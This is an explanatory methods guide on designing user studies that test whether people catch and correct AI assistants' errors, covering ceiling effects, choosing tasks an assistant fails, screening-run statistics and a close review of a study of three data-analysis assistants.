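# Designing user studies of AI assistants in which people have to check the AI's work

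## What these studies test, and why an assistant that succeeds alone spoils them

A user study of an AI assistant is an experiment in which people do tasks with the assistant while researchers record what they do and how good the results are. Most such studies test whether people get better or faster results with one interface than with another. Some focus on how people check the assistant's work. In these, the assistant does most of the task but gets some of it wrong, and researchers test whether an interface helps people notice and correct the errors.

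The assistants in these studies are human-in-the-loop systems, which let a person review and steer the work instead of only receiving the result. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who uses a web-browsing assistant to book a shuttle to work. The assistant drafts a plan, and the employee corrects the booking link in it, then later takes over the browser to pick a different seat. The assistant stops to get payment details and approval. When it has finished, the employee reviews its actions to make sure it booked the right shuttle. This last step is verification, which is anything a person does to find out whether the assistant's output is correct. Changing the link and the seat is steering. Steering depends on verification because, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out, people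 have to find a problem before they can take control and correct it.

### The parts of a comparison

HANSEL is a tool that displays the web pages behind an AI agent's answer and highlights the relevant passages. Its developers tested it with 14 participants, who each worked through eight tasks (*HANSEL*, 2026). Each task was a question that an agent had already answered, such as how much a family would save with an annual membership at a children's museum in Seattle. Participants had five minutes to accept the agent's answer or submit a better one. They did four tasks with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat interface that showed the answer and links to its sources. The two interfaces are the study's conditions, and the chat interface is the baseline, the condition with which the researchers compared their new system. A trial is one participant doing one task in one condition, so this study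 had 112 trials.

Researchers usually record time, errors or success in each trial, often with a questionnaire about satisfaction or effort. As far as possible, only the interface should vary. MIT's *Experiment Design* (2018), a course reading, recommends equivalent training for every interface, because an enthusiastic introduction to the new one can produce a difference by itself. It also warns against relying on single trials, in which chance variation can obscure the interface's effect.

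Every participant in the HANSEL study used both interfaces, which makes it a within-subjects design. In a between-subjects design, each participant is assigned to only one condition, and the researchers compare groups of people. In *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, MacKenzie generally prefers within-subjects designs because they need fewer participants and because someone who is naturally meticulous or reckless will be so in every condition. The second advantage matters a lot in studies of how carefully people check.

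The drawback of testing each participant in more than one condition is carryover, the effect that using one condition has on behaviour in the next. The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* lists practice, fatigue and a better chance of guessing what the researchers hope to find as examples. In a checking study, a person who has just caught the assistant in a blunder will probably also read the next output with more suspicion, whatever interface it appears in. Researchers deal with carryover by counterbalancing, which means varying the order and pairing of conditions and tasks across participants so that neither favours one condition. In the simplest scheme, half the participants start with the new system and half with the baseline, as in the HANSEL study.

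### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a researcher builds an interface that makes errors easier to see and tests it on ten tasks, nine of which the assistant gets right by itself. A participant who accepts every output without reading it scores 9, while one who checks everything and fixes the one error scores 10. Perfect checking therefore adds only one point over no checking, which leaves little room to measure whether the interface helps.

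The nine tasks are cases of automatic success: the assistant reaches a correct result without the participant checking or correcting anything. A little algebra shows how much they cost. Let *s* be the share of tasks that end in automatic success, and *r* the share of the assistant's failures that participants find and repair. If participants leave correct outputs alone, their expected score is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

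and an interface that raises *r* from *r*₀ to *r*₁ raises the score by (1 − *s*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀). Say the new interface is excellent and doubles the repair rate, from 30% to 60%. With nine automatic successes in ten, the average score goes from 9.3 to 9.6. If the assistant fails on all ten tasks, the same interface takes the score from 3 to 6.

An assistant that usually succeeds alone also wastes trials. If twelve participants do ten tasks each and the assistant makes an error in one trial out of ten, only 12 of the 120 trials contain an error that anyone could find. In a study that splits trials evenly between two interfaces, only six trials per interface can show whether people catch mistakes.

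The formula also overestimates scores, because people sometimes reject correct output. A participant who fixes the one real error but changes one of the nine right answers to a wrong one scores 9, the same as a participant who read nothing. Accepting wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting correct output is called underreliance. Mozannar and colleagues give both as the reason people working with an AI have so often done worse than the person or the AI would alone. The total score doesn't show that these two participants have opposite problems and would need different help.

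A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone succeeds in every condition, so the results cannot tell the conditions apart. Researchers can predict one before recruiting participants. For experiments on charts, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes calculating two scores in advance: the best possible without looking at the chart, and the best possible with perfect use of it. In the paper's example, a person uses a temperature forecast to decide whether to salt a car park. The person loses 100 points for failing to salt before a frost and 10 for salting needlessly. Given the paper's figures for how often it freezes, someone who ignores the forecast and never salts loses about 8 points per decision, while a perfect reader of the forecast loses about 5.7. The chart can therefore improve anyone's score by at most about 2.3 points per decision,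 however good its design.

In the invented study, the same two numbers are 9 and 10. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same reasoning to people who receive AI recommendations, and uses the performance of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, as the lower number. The gap between the two numbers limits what good checking can add, but people can still fall far below 9 if an interface leads them to spoil correct work. A study full of tasks the AI gets right on its own could therefore expose a harmful interface, but it is close to useless for recognising a helpful one.

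Task completion can still be near its ceiling even when the assistant cannot succeed alone. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three data-analysis assistants that always failed when left alone. Participants, who could get hints from the experimenter, still finished all but 7 of 108 trials.

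### Why the assistant's own score does not answer the question

Developers mostly measure assistants with benchmarks, in which the assistant works by itself on a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are cheap and quick, but the assistant with the higher score isn't necessarily the one people do best with. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that scoring an assistant alone measures something different from scoring a person who works with it. Two large experiments support their argument.

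For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a widely used benchmark and had them answered by a language model alone, by people alone, and by people chatting with the model. The stronger of the two models they tested beat the weaker by 25 percentage points when each worked alone. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. It shrank partly because people typed the questions less completely than a benchmark does, and partly because they sometimes recognised the model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them. The models' solo results also did not reliably show which questions people would get right with their help. The question-by-question correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.45, and the researchers would have expected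 at least 0.88 if both measured the same thing.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a much wider gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and how urgently to seek care. The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group that mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The models often lacked information because many participants described only part of the case. Participants also did little to filter out wrong suggestions, since 34% of the conditions the models mentioned in conversation were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final answers.

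Both experiments used models that newer ones have long overtaken, so the percentages are dated, but the argument about method doesn't depend on them. An assistant's solo score doesn't show how people respond to its wrong answers, because nobody saw those answers during the test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks for agents, most of which record whether the agent reaches a given output but not how well people can oversee it.

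Running the assistant alone is still useful when designing a user study. Kulveit and colleagues would keep such tests for fast, cheap screening and save real participants for the questions that need them. For a study of verification, the screening run shows whether the assistant fails on a candidate task at all.

### What a task has to offer

Failure alone does not make a task usable. A task meant to show whether people catch and correct errors has to meet four requirements at the same time:

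1. The assistant fails on it without help.
2. A participant can find the failure.
3. A participant can repair it in the time allowed.
4. The researchers know the right answer.

The opposite of the first requirement is sometimes the right choice, which shows how much depends on the research question. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment on how people treat others who have used AI for a task, here counting emoji in a grid. The experimenters kept only grids that the model had counted correctly, because wrong advice would have muddied a study about attitudes. Someone studying verification would have wanted the grids they threw away. (Most verification studies do mix in some correct outputs, since otherwise a participant could do well by rejecting everything.)

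Making tasks very hard can meet the first requirement, but it tends to break the second. In pilot runs, Chang and colleagues found that college mathematics was beyond most of their participants, who tended to take the model's first answer without much discussion. The team cut the number of such questions. On tasks that hard, every interface looks equally bad, regardless of its design.

People can also find an error without being able to repair it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to work out, with a browsing agent, what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. Researchers who count only correct final answers cannot distinguish those three from the three who noticed nothing. The HANSEL study included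 a failure that was much easier to repair. The agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit but had set its other filters correctly, so a participant only had to change the location. Where participants only judge an output right or wrong, as in the later experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the study drops the third requirement and does not test whether people can repair errors.

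The aquarium task also had trouble with the fourth requirement. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and participants who noticed this wanted to use different prices (the average, the highest or the weekend price), so there was no single correct figure to mark their answers against. In their next study, the researchers used only questions whose answers could be marked correct or incorrect. Bean and colleagues settled the correct answers before recruiting anyone. Three doctors revised each medical case until they all agreed on how urgently the patient needed care, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

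A task can meet all four requirements and still produce no useful data if participants don't care about the result. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) used tasks that were familiar, quick and of some personal importance to the user, because people with no investment in the result "could trivially declare victory". In the study data, someone who does that looks the same as someone who searched hard for the error and missed it.

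## One study from start to finish: three data-analysis assistants and six tasks they always failed

Kazemitabaar and colleagues wanted to make it easier for people to check and correct an AI that analyses data. They began by watching 15 people use ChatGPT with a plugin that wrote and ran code. Its replies averaged 24 lines of code and 134 words of explanation, and participants often lost track of what the AI had assumed. Of the 301 prompts participants typed, 36 corrected an assumption. One participant had to explain that a row of data could belong to several classes, not only to the closest one.

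The researchers then built two assistants that show their assumptions and let people edit them, and compared both with an ordinary chat assistant. Their six tasks come close to meeting all four requirements, so the study is a useful model for choosing tasks, although the way they ran the trials is more debatable.

### Three assistants on one model

All three assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI. The user uploaded a data file and typed a question, and the assistant wrote and ran Python code to answer it. The assistants differed in how much they did before the user could step in.

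The baseline, Conversational, imitates ChatGPT's data-analysis tool. It lists its assumptions and immediately writes and runs code for the whole task. Users cannot edit the assumptions or the code, so if something is wrong they have to describe the change in another prompt.

Stepwise breaks the task into small steps. For each step, it lists assumptions and the action that follows from each, and the user can edit, add or delete them. It then writes and runs the step's code, which the user can also edit, before proposing the next step.

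Phasewise handles the whole task at once, in three phases. It first shows the columns of the data file that seem relevant, along with its assumptions about each and some descriptive statistics. It then writes a plan in plain language, and finally the code. Users can edit all of this.

In all three assistants, users can read the code and open the intermediate tables it produces. Stepwise and Phasewise also have a side panel where users can ask what a piece of code does, generate a replacement for a line, or run a separate query on the data without cluttering the main analysis.

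### Six tasks with two issues each

The tasks came from ARCADE, a benchmark of 1,082 data-analysis problems described in *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022). Its developers hired data scientists to word the queries as they would for an AI assistant. The queries are short, and about 45% of those in a sample the developers examined left something unspecified, usually the layout of the result, such as which columns to show.

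Gaps like that change how an answer looks more than whether it is right. Kazemitabaar and colleagues needed clear errors, so they picked tasks and altered them and their data files, adding inconsistent formats and changing how values were distributed. They avoided tasks that required specialist knowledge and aimed for ones that a participant could solve in 15 minutes. Each of the final tasks had two known issues that the assistant would get wrong if nobody intervened:

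| Task | What the query asks for | First issue | Second issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The five top-rated Nivea products | Misses Nivea's sub-brands | Does not extract clean numbers from the ratings |
| 2 | The most common tag for each theme of anime series | Does not split the themes at the commas | Overlooks inconsistent letter case |
| 3 | The 20 most popular Korean dramas with only one genre | Accepts "Unknown" as a genre | Ignores extreme outliers in the votes |
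| 4 | The ten best-paid remote positions at US companies | Does not clean the country codes | Does not use the column that records remote work |
| 5 | The five Bollywood films with the highest percentage return | Does not clean the budgets | Does not work out missing revenue from the Indian and worldwide figures |
| 6 | The three lowest-scoring EuroLeague basketball matches | Picks the wrong columns for the scores | Does not combine scores by game and round |

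Task 2 shows how the two issues work together. Each series has one cell for its themes and one for its tags, and a cell can hold several words with commas between them. The researchers changed the file so that only the first word in each cell had a capital letter. Five invented series are enough to see what goes wrong:

| Series | Themes | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| A | Music, school | Drama, comedy |
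| B | Music | Drama, comedy |
| C | Music | Drama, action |
| D | Music | Comedy, romance |
| E | School, music | Comedy, fantasy |

A correct analysis splits every cell at the commas and puts all the words in the same case. All five series then count towards music, and its most common tag is comedy, with four series against three for drama.

An assistant that does not split the themes treats "Music, school" as a separate theme and spreads the five series over three entries. Anyone who reads the list of themes can see that. Suppose a participant notices and gets the assistant to split the cells and merge "Music" with "music". The code still counts "Comedy" and "comedy" as different tags, with two series each. Drama always comes first in its cell, so its three series are counted together and it wins. This answer is wrong but looks reasonable, and the participant will only find the error by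 looking at the tags or checking how the code treats capital letters.

Before recruiting participants, the researchers ran each task ten times on each assistant. All 180 runs failed, although ten failures in a row do not prove that an eleventh run would fail. The researchers give no failure rates for the original tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from their changes.

### What the failures say about assistants now

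These runs show what GPT-4 Turbo got wrong, but nobody can simply repeat them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the model's preview versions on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the remaining version for shutdown on 23 October.

Messy data still caused problems for a stronger model a year after the study. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted faults in clean tables, including missing values, outliers and inconsistent formats such as mixed letter case. They designed each fault so that ignoring it would make a calculation fail or give the wrong answer. When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 100% on the clean tables, but its performance dropped by 59% on the altered ones. Gu and colleagues tested both versions, so they could attribute the drop to the faults. It is harder to establish why the assistants failed the six tasks of 2024.

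Current models also fail on data that contain no such faults. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), who work for the company TextQL, simulated the records of a food-delivery business for *Argo-Bench*, deliberately kept them consistent, and gave 14 models 210 tasks to do with them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved only 34.8% of the tasks. In many failed runs, the model applied a sound method to the wrong quantity or record. In one task, models had to work out how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app reported every half hour while a courier was idle, but the database kept only the hourly reports, and 46 of 47 completed runs got all twelve months wrong.

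A 2026 assistant might handle the capital letters in Task 2 correctly, so anyone who copies the design has to screen the tasks again with the assistant they plan to use.

### The sessions

The 18 participants came from a large research university. All of them wrote Python and regularly analysed data, and 14 used a language model for coding at least once a week. Each participant did two tasks with each of the three assistants, which gave 36 trials per assistant. The researchers varied the order of the assistants but always gave the tasks in the order 1 to 6. A session took about two and a half hours, and participants received a £50 gift card.

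With each assistant, participants had a ten-minute tutorial, a five-minute warm-up and up to 15 minutes for each task. A questionnaire and a short interview followed. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens.

The lead author ran every session and began each task by explaining the data file and its relevant columns. This may have made some errors easier to find. In Tasks 4 and 6, for example, one of the issues is that the assistant uses the wrong columns, and participants had just heard which ones were relevant.

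The researchers wrote the opening query, and participants were free to steer the assistant from there. Participants also knew they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes, which probably made them more watchful than they would be at work.

When participants thought their result was correct, they told the experimenter, who compared it with the expected one. If an issue remained, the experimenter gave a hint about it and the participant carried on. Each task had two possible hints, one for each issue. A trial counted as completed if the participant resolved both issues within the 15 minutes, with or without hints.

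### What participants achieved and how they felt about it

| | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Trials not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints given | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean time per task | 9 min 3 s | 10 min 58 s | 9 min 48 s |

One participant accounted for three of the seven uncompleted trials, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues considered seven too few to compare statistically. In 31 trials, participants declared success while an issue remained. There were also 31 hints in total, which suggests that people who stopped too early had usually fixed one issue and missed the other.

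Participants needed the most hints with the baseline, but differences at least this large would turn up in about 61% of such studies even if the assistants had no effect on the number of hints (p = .606). With only 18 participants, this result does not show that the assistants are equally good. The times did not differ significantly either, and the researchers treat them as only indicative because thinking aloud interferes with timing.

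The questionnaire results were clearer. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise (p = .001) and Phasewise (p = .004) than with the baseline. They also found it easier to step in and fix the AI's mistakes (p = .011 and .012) and to verify its responses (p = .016 for both). They did not report that either new assistant was easier to steer towards the solution they wanted, or that they felt more successful. They felt more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the baseline (p = .008).

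The result for the verification ratings is only just significant. The researchers lowered the usual threshold of .05 to .016 because they compared three pairs of assistants, but they did not lower it further to account for asking eight rating questions. If they had, the result would no longer be significant.

Participants said that checking was easier with the new assistants, but the number of errors they missed is not firm evidence that they checked better. The recordings show how an interface can expose a particular error. In Task 3, one participant spotted the "Unknown" genre in Phasewise's column statistics and immediately corrected the assumption. Another plotted a column in the side panel to choose a cut-off for outliers. Participants ran 82 of these side queries, about three quarters of them to understand the data. One participant admitted that with the baseline's fixed assumptions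 they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

These observations cover a few people and do not show how often each feature led someone to an error. Still, the researchers mainly wanted this kind of evidence. They call the study exploratory, meaning they were looking for patterns and ideas instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

### What the hints hid

Completion rates were at or near the maximum because the experimenter would point out anything a participant missed. Participants who needed a hint usually ended a trial with the same result as those who had checked carefully.

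The figures from before the hints leave much more room for differences. Subtracting the 31 trials with an early declaration of success and the seven unfinished ones leaves at least 70 of the 108 trials, or 65%, in which people resolved both issues without a hint. If each early declaration led to one hint, as the totals suggest, that is at least 22 of 36 trials with Conversational and at least 24 with each of the others. (The true numbers are slightly higher if some unfinished trials also involved a hint.)

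Stepwise also looks less impressive by this count than by hints alone. Participants using Stepwise needed the fewest hints but left the most trials unfinished, and someone who runs out of time before declaring success cannot declare it wrongly. A study that uses hints should therefore report how many trials in each condition ended correctly at the first declaration, and report final completion separately.

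Giving hints made sense because the study was about steering as well as verification, and a participant who missed an issue would have had nothing to repair. With the hints, nearly everyone worked through both repairs and could comment on what repairing was like. But a hint adds to carryover, because it warns the participant that a plausible answer can contain an error. All six tasks contained errors, so a participant who distrusted every first answer would always have been right.

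### What the baseline lacked

People may have rated Stepwise and Phasewise higher for control simply because both let them edit the code, which Conversational did not. The researchers were interested in a different explanation, that it helps to break an analysis into parts with editable assumptions.

Many participants found this frustrating. One said that with editable code, "I can just correct things which I know myself instead of prompting again." Another copied a line of code out of the baseline, edited it inside a prompt and asked the AI to put it back. Someone who has to do that will give low ratings for control and ease of fixing mistakes, and an ordinary code editor would solve the problem without breaking down tasks. The side panel complicates the verification ratings in the same way, because the baseline lacked one and participants used the panel mainly to look into the data.

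The editable assumptions probably contributed something. Several participants praised them specifically, and some said that working in small steps made them reflect more or consider unusual cases. But the study cannot separate these effects. A chat assistant with a code editor and the same side panel would have been a better baseline for doing so. The study's actual baseline tests the more practical question of whether people prefer the new assistants, as complete packages, to something like the ChatGPT tool of the time. Some participants still preferred the chat, including one who explained, "I know exactly how writing a prompt is going to affect it."

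### The limitations the researchers accepted

Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they made the tasks messier by hand so that the assistants would always fail, and that this may have reduced the study's ecological validity, its resemblance to real use. Giving participants the opening query had the same drawback. In practice people write their own queries, and the study could not show what happens when people phrase the same request differently.

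They accepted this because every participant then had the same need to verify and steer, which made the assistants easier to compare. Letting participants write the query would also have introduced variation, because people copy the wording of a task description to different degrees. I think the tradeoff was reasonable for comparing interfaces, but it gave less control than it might seem to.

The assistants wrote their code live, so the same query could produce different code for different participants. Every result in the screening runs was wrong, but the errors may have differed from run to run.

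The researchers also worried that participants might favour an assistant because it was new or because they thought it was the experimenter's own work. The experimenter therefore did not present the assistants as their own and asked about concrete experiences instead of general opinions. The researchers then compared the answers with screen recordings and usage logs. This comparison guards against bias in the interview comments better than in the questionnaire ratings, which recordings cannot confirm. However, all the significant differences between the assistants were in those ratings.

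Finally, participants spent only about 30 minutes on tasks with each assistant. Some effects fade as people get used to a tool, and others appear only after long use. The researchers suggest following people over a longer period, with diaries or short questionnaires during their normal work.

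## Finding tasks that the assistant fails and a person can put right

When participants will use a live assistant, which works out each task afresh, researchers can find suitable tasks in five steps:

1. Draw candidates from a benchmark or from people's real work.
2. Settle the right answer to each.
3. Run the assistant alone on every candidate, several times in each condition.
4. Alter or drop the tasks it solves.
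5. Pilot the remaining tasks with people like the intended participants.

Researchers who store one failed run and show it to everyone, or who plant the errors themselves, can skip parts of this.

### From candidates to usable failures

A researcher needs many more candidate tasks than the study will use. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, the two best agents completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. At that rate, forty tasks drawn at random would produce about 15 failures in a single run, and not all of those would be usable.

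Some failures leave participants with nothing to check. For example, an agent may run out of steps before it gives an answer. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. One of the two agents usually froze without an error message when this happened, and many participants didn't notice that it had failed. Such failures matter to users, but a study of how people catch errors needs finished work with a mistake in it, so researchers should record how each screening run failed as well as whether it did.

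If researchers settle the correct answer before the assistant's first run, a fluent output can't influence what they count as correct. When the task is to change something rather than answer a question, the "answer" is a list of changes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) specifies what an agent must change and what it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message.

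An apparent failure can also be a marking error. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a benchmark called CORE-Bench after the team changed its harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. Automatic judges also make errors. According to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, that benchmark's own language-model judge agrees with human judges about 85% of the time. A user study needs only a few tasks, so researchers can read every output themselves.

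Researchers have to screen tasks in every condition of the study because the harness, the software through which the model acts, can matter as much as the model. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of running GPT-5.4 on 200 long browsing tasks. The model completed 33.5% of them when it worked from screenshots and 77.5% when it wrote terminal commands. If two conditions in a user study differed that much, participants in one would have far fewer errors to find.

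### Making a solved task harder

If the assistant already solves a task, researchers can often make the task usable by changing the data or the website around it. Yin, Guan and colleagues' benchmark, BreakingWeb, pairs each of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites with the same task on a changed version of the site. The changes lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points, but lowered human participants' success rate on their first attempt by only 10 points.

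Altering a task doesn't always make agents fail it. The agents still solved about half of the tasks they had solved on the normal site, so altered tasks need to be screened again. The human results are only partly relevant to a verification study because participants did the tasks themselves. This shows that people could get around the obstacles, but not that they would notice when an agent had failed to.

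BreakingWeb's five rules for changes are a good starting point for a user study. A change must be the same every time, leave a detectable trace, allow a competent user to recover in a few extra actions, test mainly one skill, and resemble something that goes wrong on real websites. The rule about detection needs to be stricter for human participants, because BreakingWeb counts a trace as detectable if an agent can find it in the page's code or in a server's status message, where most people would never look.

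Researchers can use inconsistent data, like the mixed capital letters in the 2024 study, to test whether people look at the data behind a result. The task becomes a trick if nobody would have a reason to look where the problem is. For example, one misspelt entry among 50,000 rows can change an answer, but finding it is mostly luck. To find out whether a task is fair, a researcher can show the file to a colleague who does not know what was altered and ask how they would check the result.

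Tasks that depend on an unstated convention test whether people notice what the request left out. The query about popular Korean dramas, for example, did not tell the assistant to discard extreme vote counts. Such a task is unfair if competent people disagree about the convention, because a participant can then fail just by disagreeing with the researchers. Having several people solve the task independently will expose most of these disagreements. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft the multi-step questions for their benchmark in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, then reviewed them by hand and discarded the ambiguous and unsolvable ones.

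A task can also depend on information or preferences that only the participant has. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, people used an agent to plan a holiday, prepare slides on a topic of their choice, or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. A generic result was unlikely to satisfy them. One participant complained that the agent had never asked, "Do I want one bed or 2?" Tasks like these test whether people compare the output with what they want. But only the participant knows the right answer, so nobody else can mark the result.

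Giving every participant the same written brief lets the researchers know what a correct result has to satisfy. The brief lists requirements, such as a budget, a latest arrival time and a need for step-free access, and each participant decides what to pass on to the assistant. The task becomes a trick if the researchers write the opening prompt, leave out a requirement and count the omission as the assistant's mistake. Some participants will paste in the whole brief, so the screening runs should include a prompt that does the same. If the assistant succeeds with that prompt, the task tests how well people give instructions more than how well they check.

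The last method is to use answers that no single page or screenshot confirms. He, Kim and colleagues asked questions such as how far apart the birthplaces of award-winning players are, or what the average tuition at a group of top universities is. Checking an answer takes several lookups and a calculation. BreakingWeb includes a more deceptive case, in which a website displays a message that a change was saved when it wasn't. This is a silent failure, a wrong result with no outward sign of error. A screenshot of the message looks like proof, and a person can discover the failure only by reopening the page. The six agents failed 70% of the runs in which this happened. A user study could fairly include such a task only if participants could reopen the page and had some reason to doubt the message.

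Agents no longer fail at tasks just because they are long. The agent that Lu and colleagues built completed 88% of the long browsing tasks when it used GPT-5.5. Agents still do badly on the tasks in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which require them to organise and display what they have found. But even the best system produced many unusable outputs. A participant would see at once that something was wrong and would have to start again, so such tasks are poorly suited to studying how people check an AI's work.

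### How many screening runs are enough

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant succeeds alone in any one run. The chance that it fails *n* runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An assistant that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing every run of a ten-run screen (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and so of appearing to always fail the task.

To find out what an unbroken series of failures rules out, researchers can calculate the success rate at which the series would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

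*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the assistant fails a task in all ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate for that task is about 26%. If it fails in all 30 of 30 runs, the bound is about 9.5%.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of passing at a true rate of 10% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 24% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 6% |
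| 20 | 14% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The bound is a worst case, and most tasks that pass will have a lower success rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the assistant's chance of succeeding on the next run after ten failures would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. Even that rate would leave about nine trials in a 108-trial study without an error to find.

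Running each task ten times gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate across a set of tasks than of the rate for any one task. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, all 180 runs failed, which puts the upper bound on the average success rate across all combinations of task and assistant at 1.7%. This bound holds even if the rates differ, because for a given average, unequal rates make it less likely that every run fails. A single combination could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

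However, the calculation for the whole set is wrong if the researchers used the same runs to choose the tasks. Suppose they screen 40 candidates, and the assistant has a 10% success rate on every one. On average, 14 tasks will fail all ten runs. Those 140 failures seem to put the average success rate below about 2%, but it is still 10%, because the researchers selected tasks whose runs happened to fail. They can avoid this error by choosing the tasks with one batch of runs and then running the final list again. Six tasks with ten new failures each give a valid upper bound of 4.9% on the average success rate.

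A single success is not enough reason to drop a task. One success in 30 runs puts the upper bound on the assistant's success rate at about 15%, almost the same as the bound from 20 failures in 20 runs. Replacing the task with one that the assistant has failed five times out of five would probably be a mistake, because five runs are much weaker evidence.

These figures all hold only if the runs are independent and the chance of success is the same in the screen and the study. Runs are not independent if the system returns a stored answer instead of producing a new one. The chance of success can change if the model or a website changes, or if participants write their own prompts. In that last case, the screen has to cover the range of wordings they are likely to use, and prompts from the pilot are a good source. Some participants will type "Are you sure?" without checking anything. If that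 is enough to make the assistant correct itself, the task requires very little verification, so a few screening runs should include a follow-up like this.

### When people find the task too easy

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two faults to correct in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first task, words written across a picture made CLIP misclassify it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's prediction towards a lower-status job. Participants made corrections by activation steering, which here meant turning components inside the model up or down and watching the prediction change.

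All eight participants fixed both faults. One fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. The researchers had shown the true label next to each image, so participants could keep adjusting components until the prediction matched it.

Labarta and colleagues call this a ceiling effect and attribute it to the obvious cues in the pictures. The tasks suited their purpose of observing how people reason with the tool. A comparison of two tools would need subtler faults, and participants should not see the right answer while they work. Counting the people who recognised each fault, instead of those who fixed it, would hardly have helped, since seven of the eight recognised the first and all eight recognised the second.

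A pilot can reveal this problem, though a small pilot does so only roughly. If all five pilot participants find an error, the share who would find it in the full study could still be as low as 55%, and if none do, it could be as high as 45%. Participants' comments are often more useful than the count. A researcher can ask where they looked, what made them suspicious and whether they accept the official answer. Varying the order of the tasks also helps. In the CLIP study, where the order was fixed, participants needed an average of 2.1 attempts for the first task and 1.5 for the second, so practice may have made the second task look easier.

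The final selection of tasks also needs a check for properties that always occur together. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) piloted ten everyday tasks with an assistant that writes a plan before acting, and kept six. Pilot participants had rated three of these as riskier, such as paying off a credit card, and three as less risky, such as setting an alarm. The assistant's plans were imperfect for all the riskier tasks and correct for all the less risky ones. If participants trusted the imperfect plans less, nobody could tell whether they had seen the errors or were just more careful with money. A small table of the chosen tasks and their properties would show this overlap before the study starts.

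### Checking has to cost less than redoing

Even a task of the right difficulty is unsuitable if checking the output takes longer than doing the work from scratch. Let *c* be the time it takes to check an output, *r* the extra time to repair a wrong one, and *d* the time to do the task without the assistant. If a share *q* of the outputs is wrong, someone who checks everything and finds every error spends on average

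*c* + *q* × *r*

If this is more than *d*, a sensible participant will ignore the assistant and do the task alone, so the study will measure how good people are at the task.

When every output is wrong, as in the 2024 study, *q* is 1, and checking and repairing together have to take less time than *d*. If a task takes 12 minutes by hand, four minutes of checking and five of repairing still save three minutes. If people can repair the output only by starting over, checking always wastes time in such a study.

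Participants can also accept the output without checking it, which takes almost no time. If they are paid the same either way, they lose nothing by doing this, and it becomes more tempting the more work checking takes. He, Kim and colleagues saw something similar in sessions that lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Their 13 participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible outputs without verifying them. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, but participants had also come to trust some of the features more, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a pilot should include a full-length session as well as single tasks.

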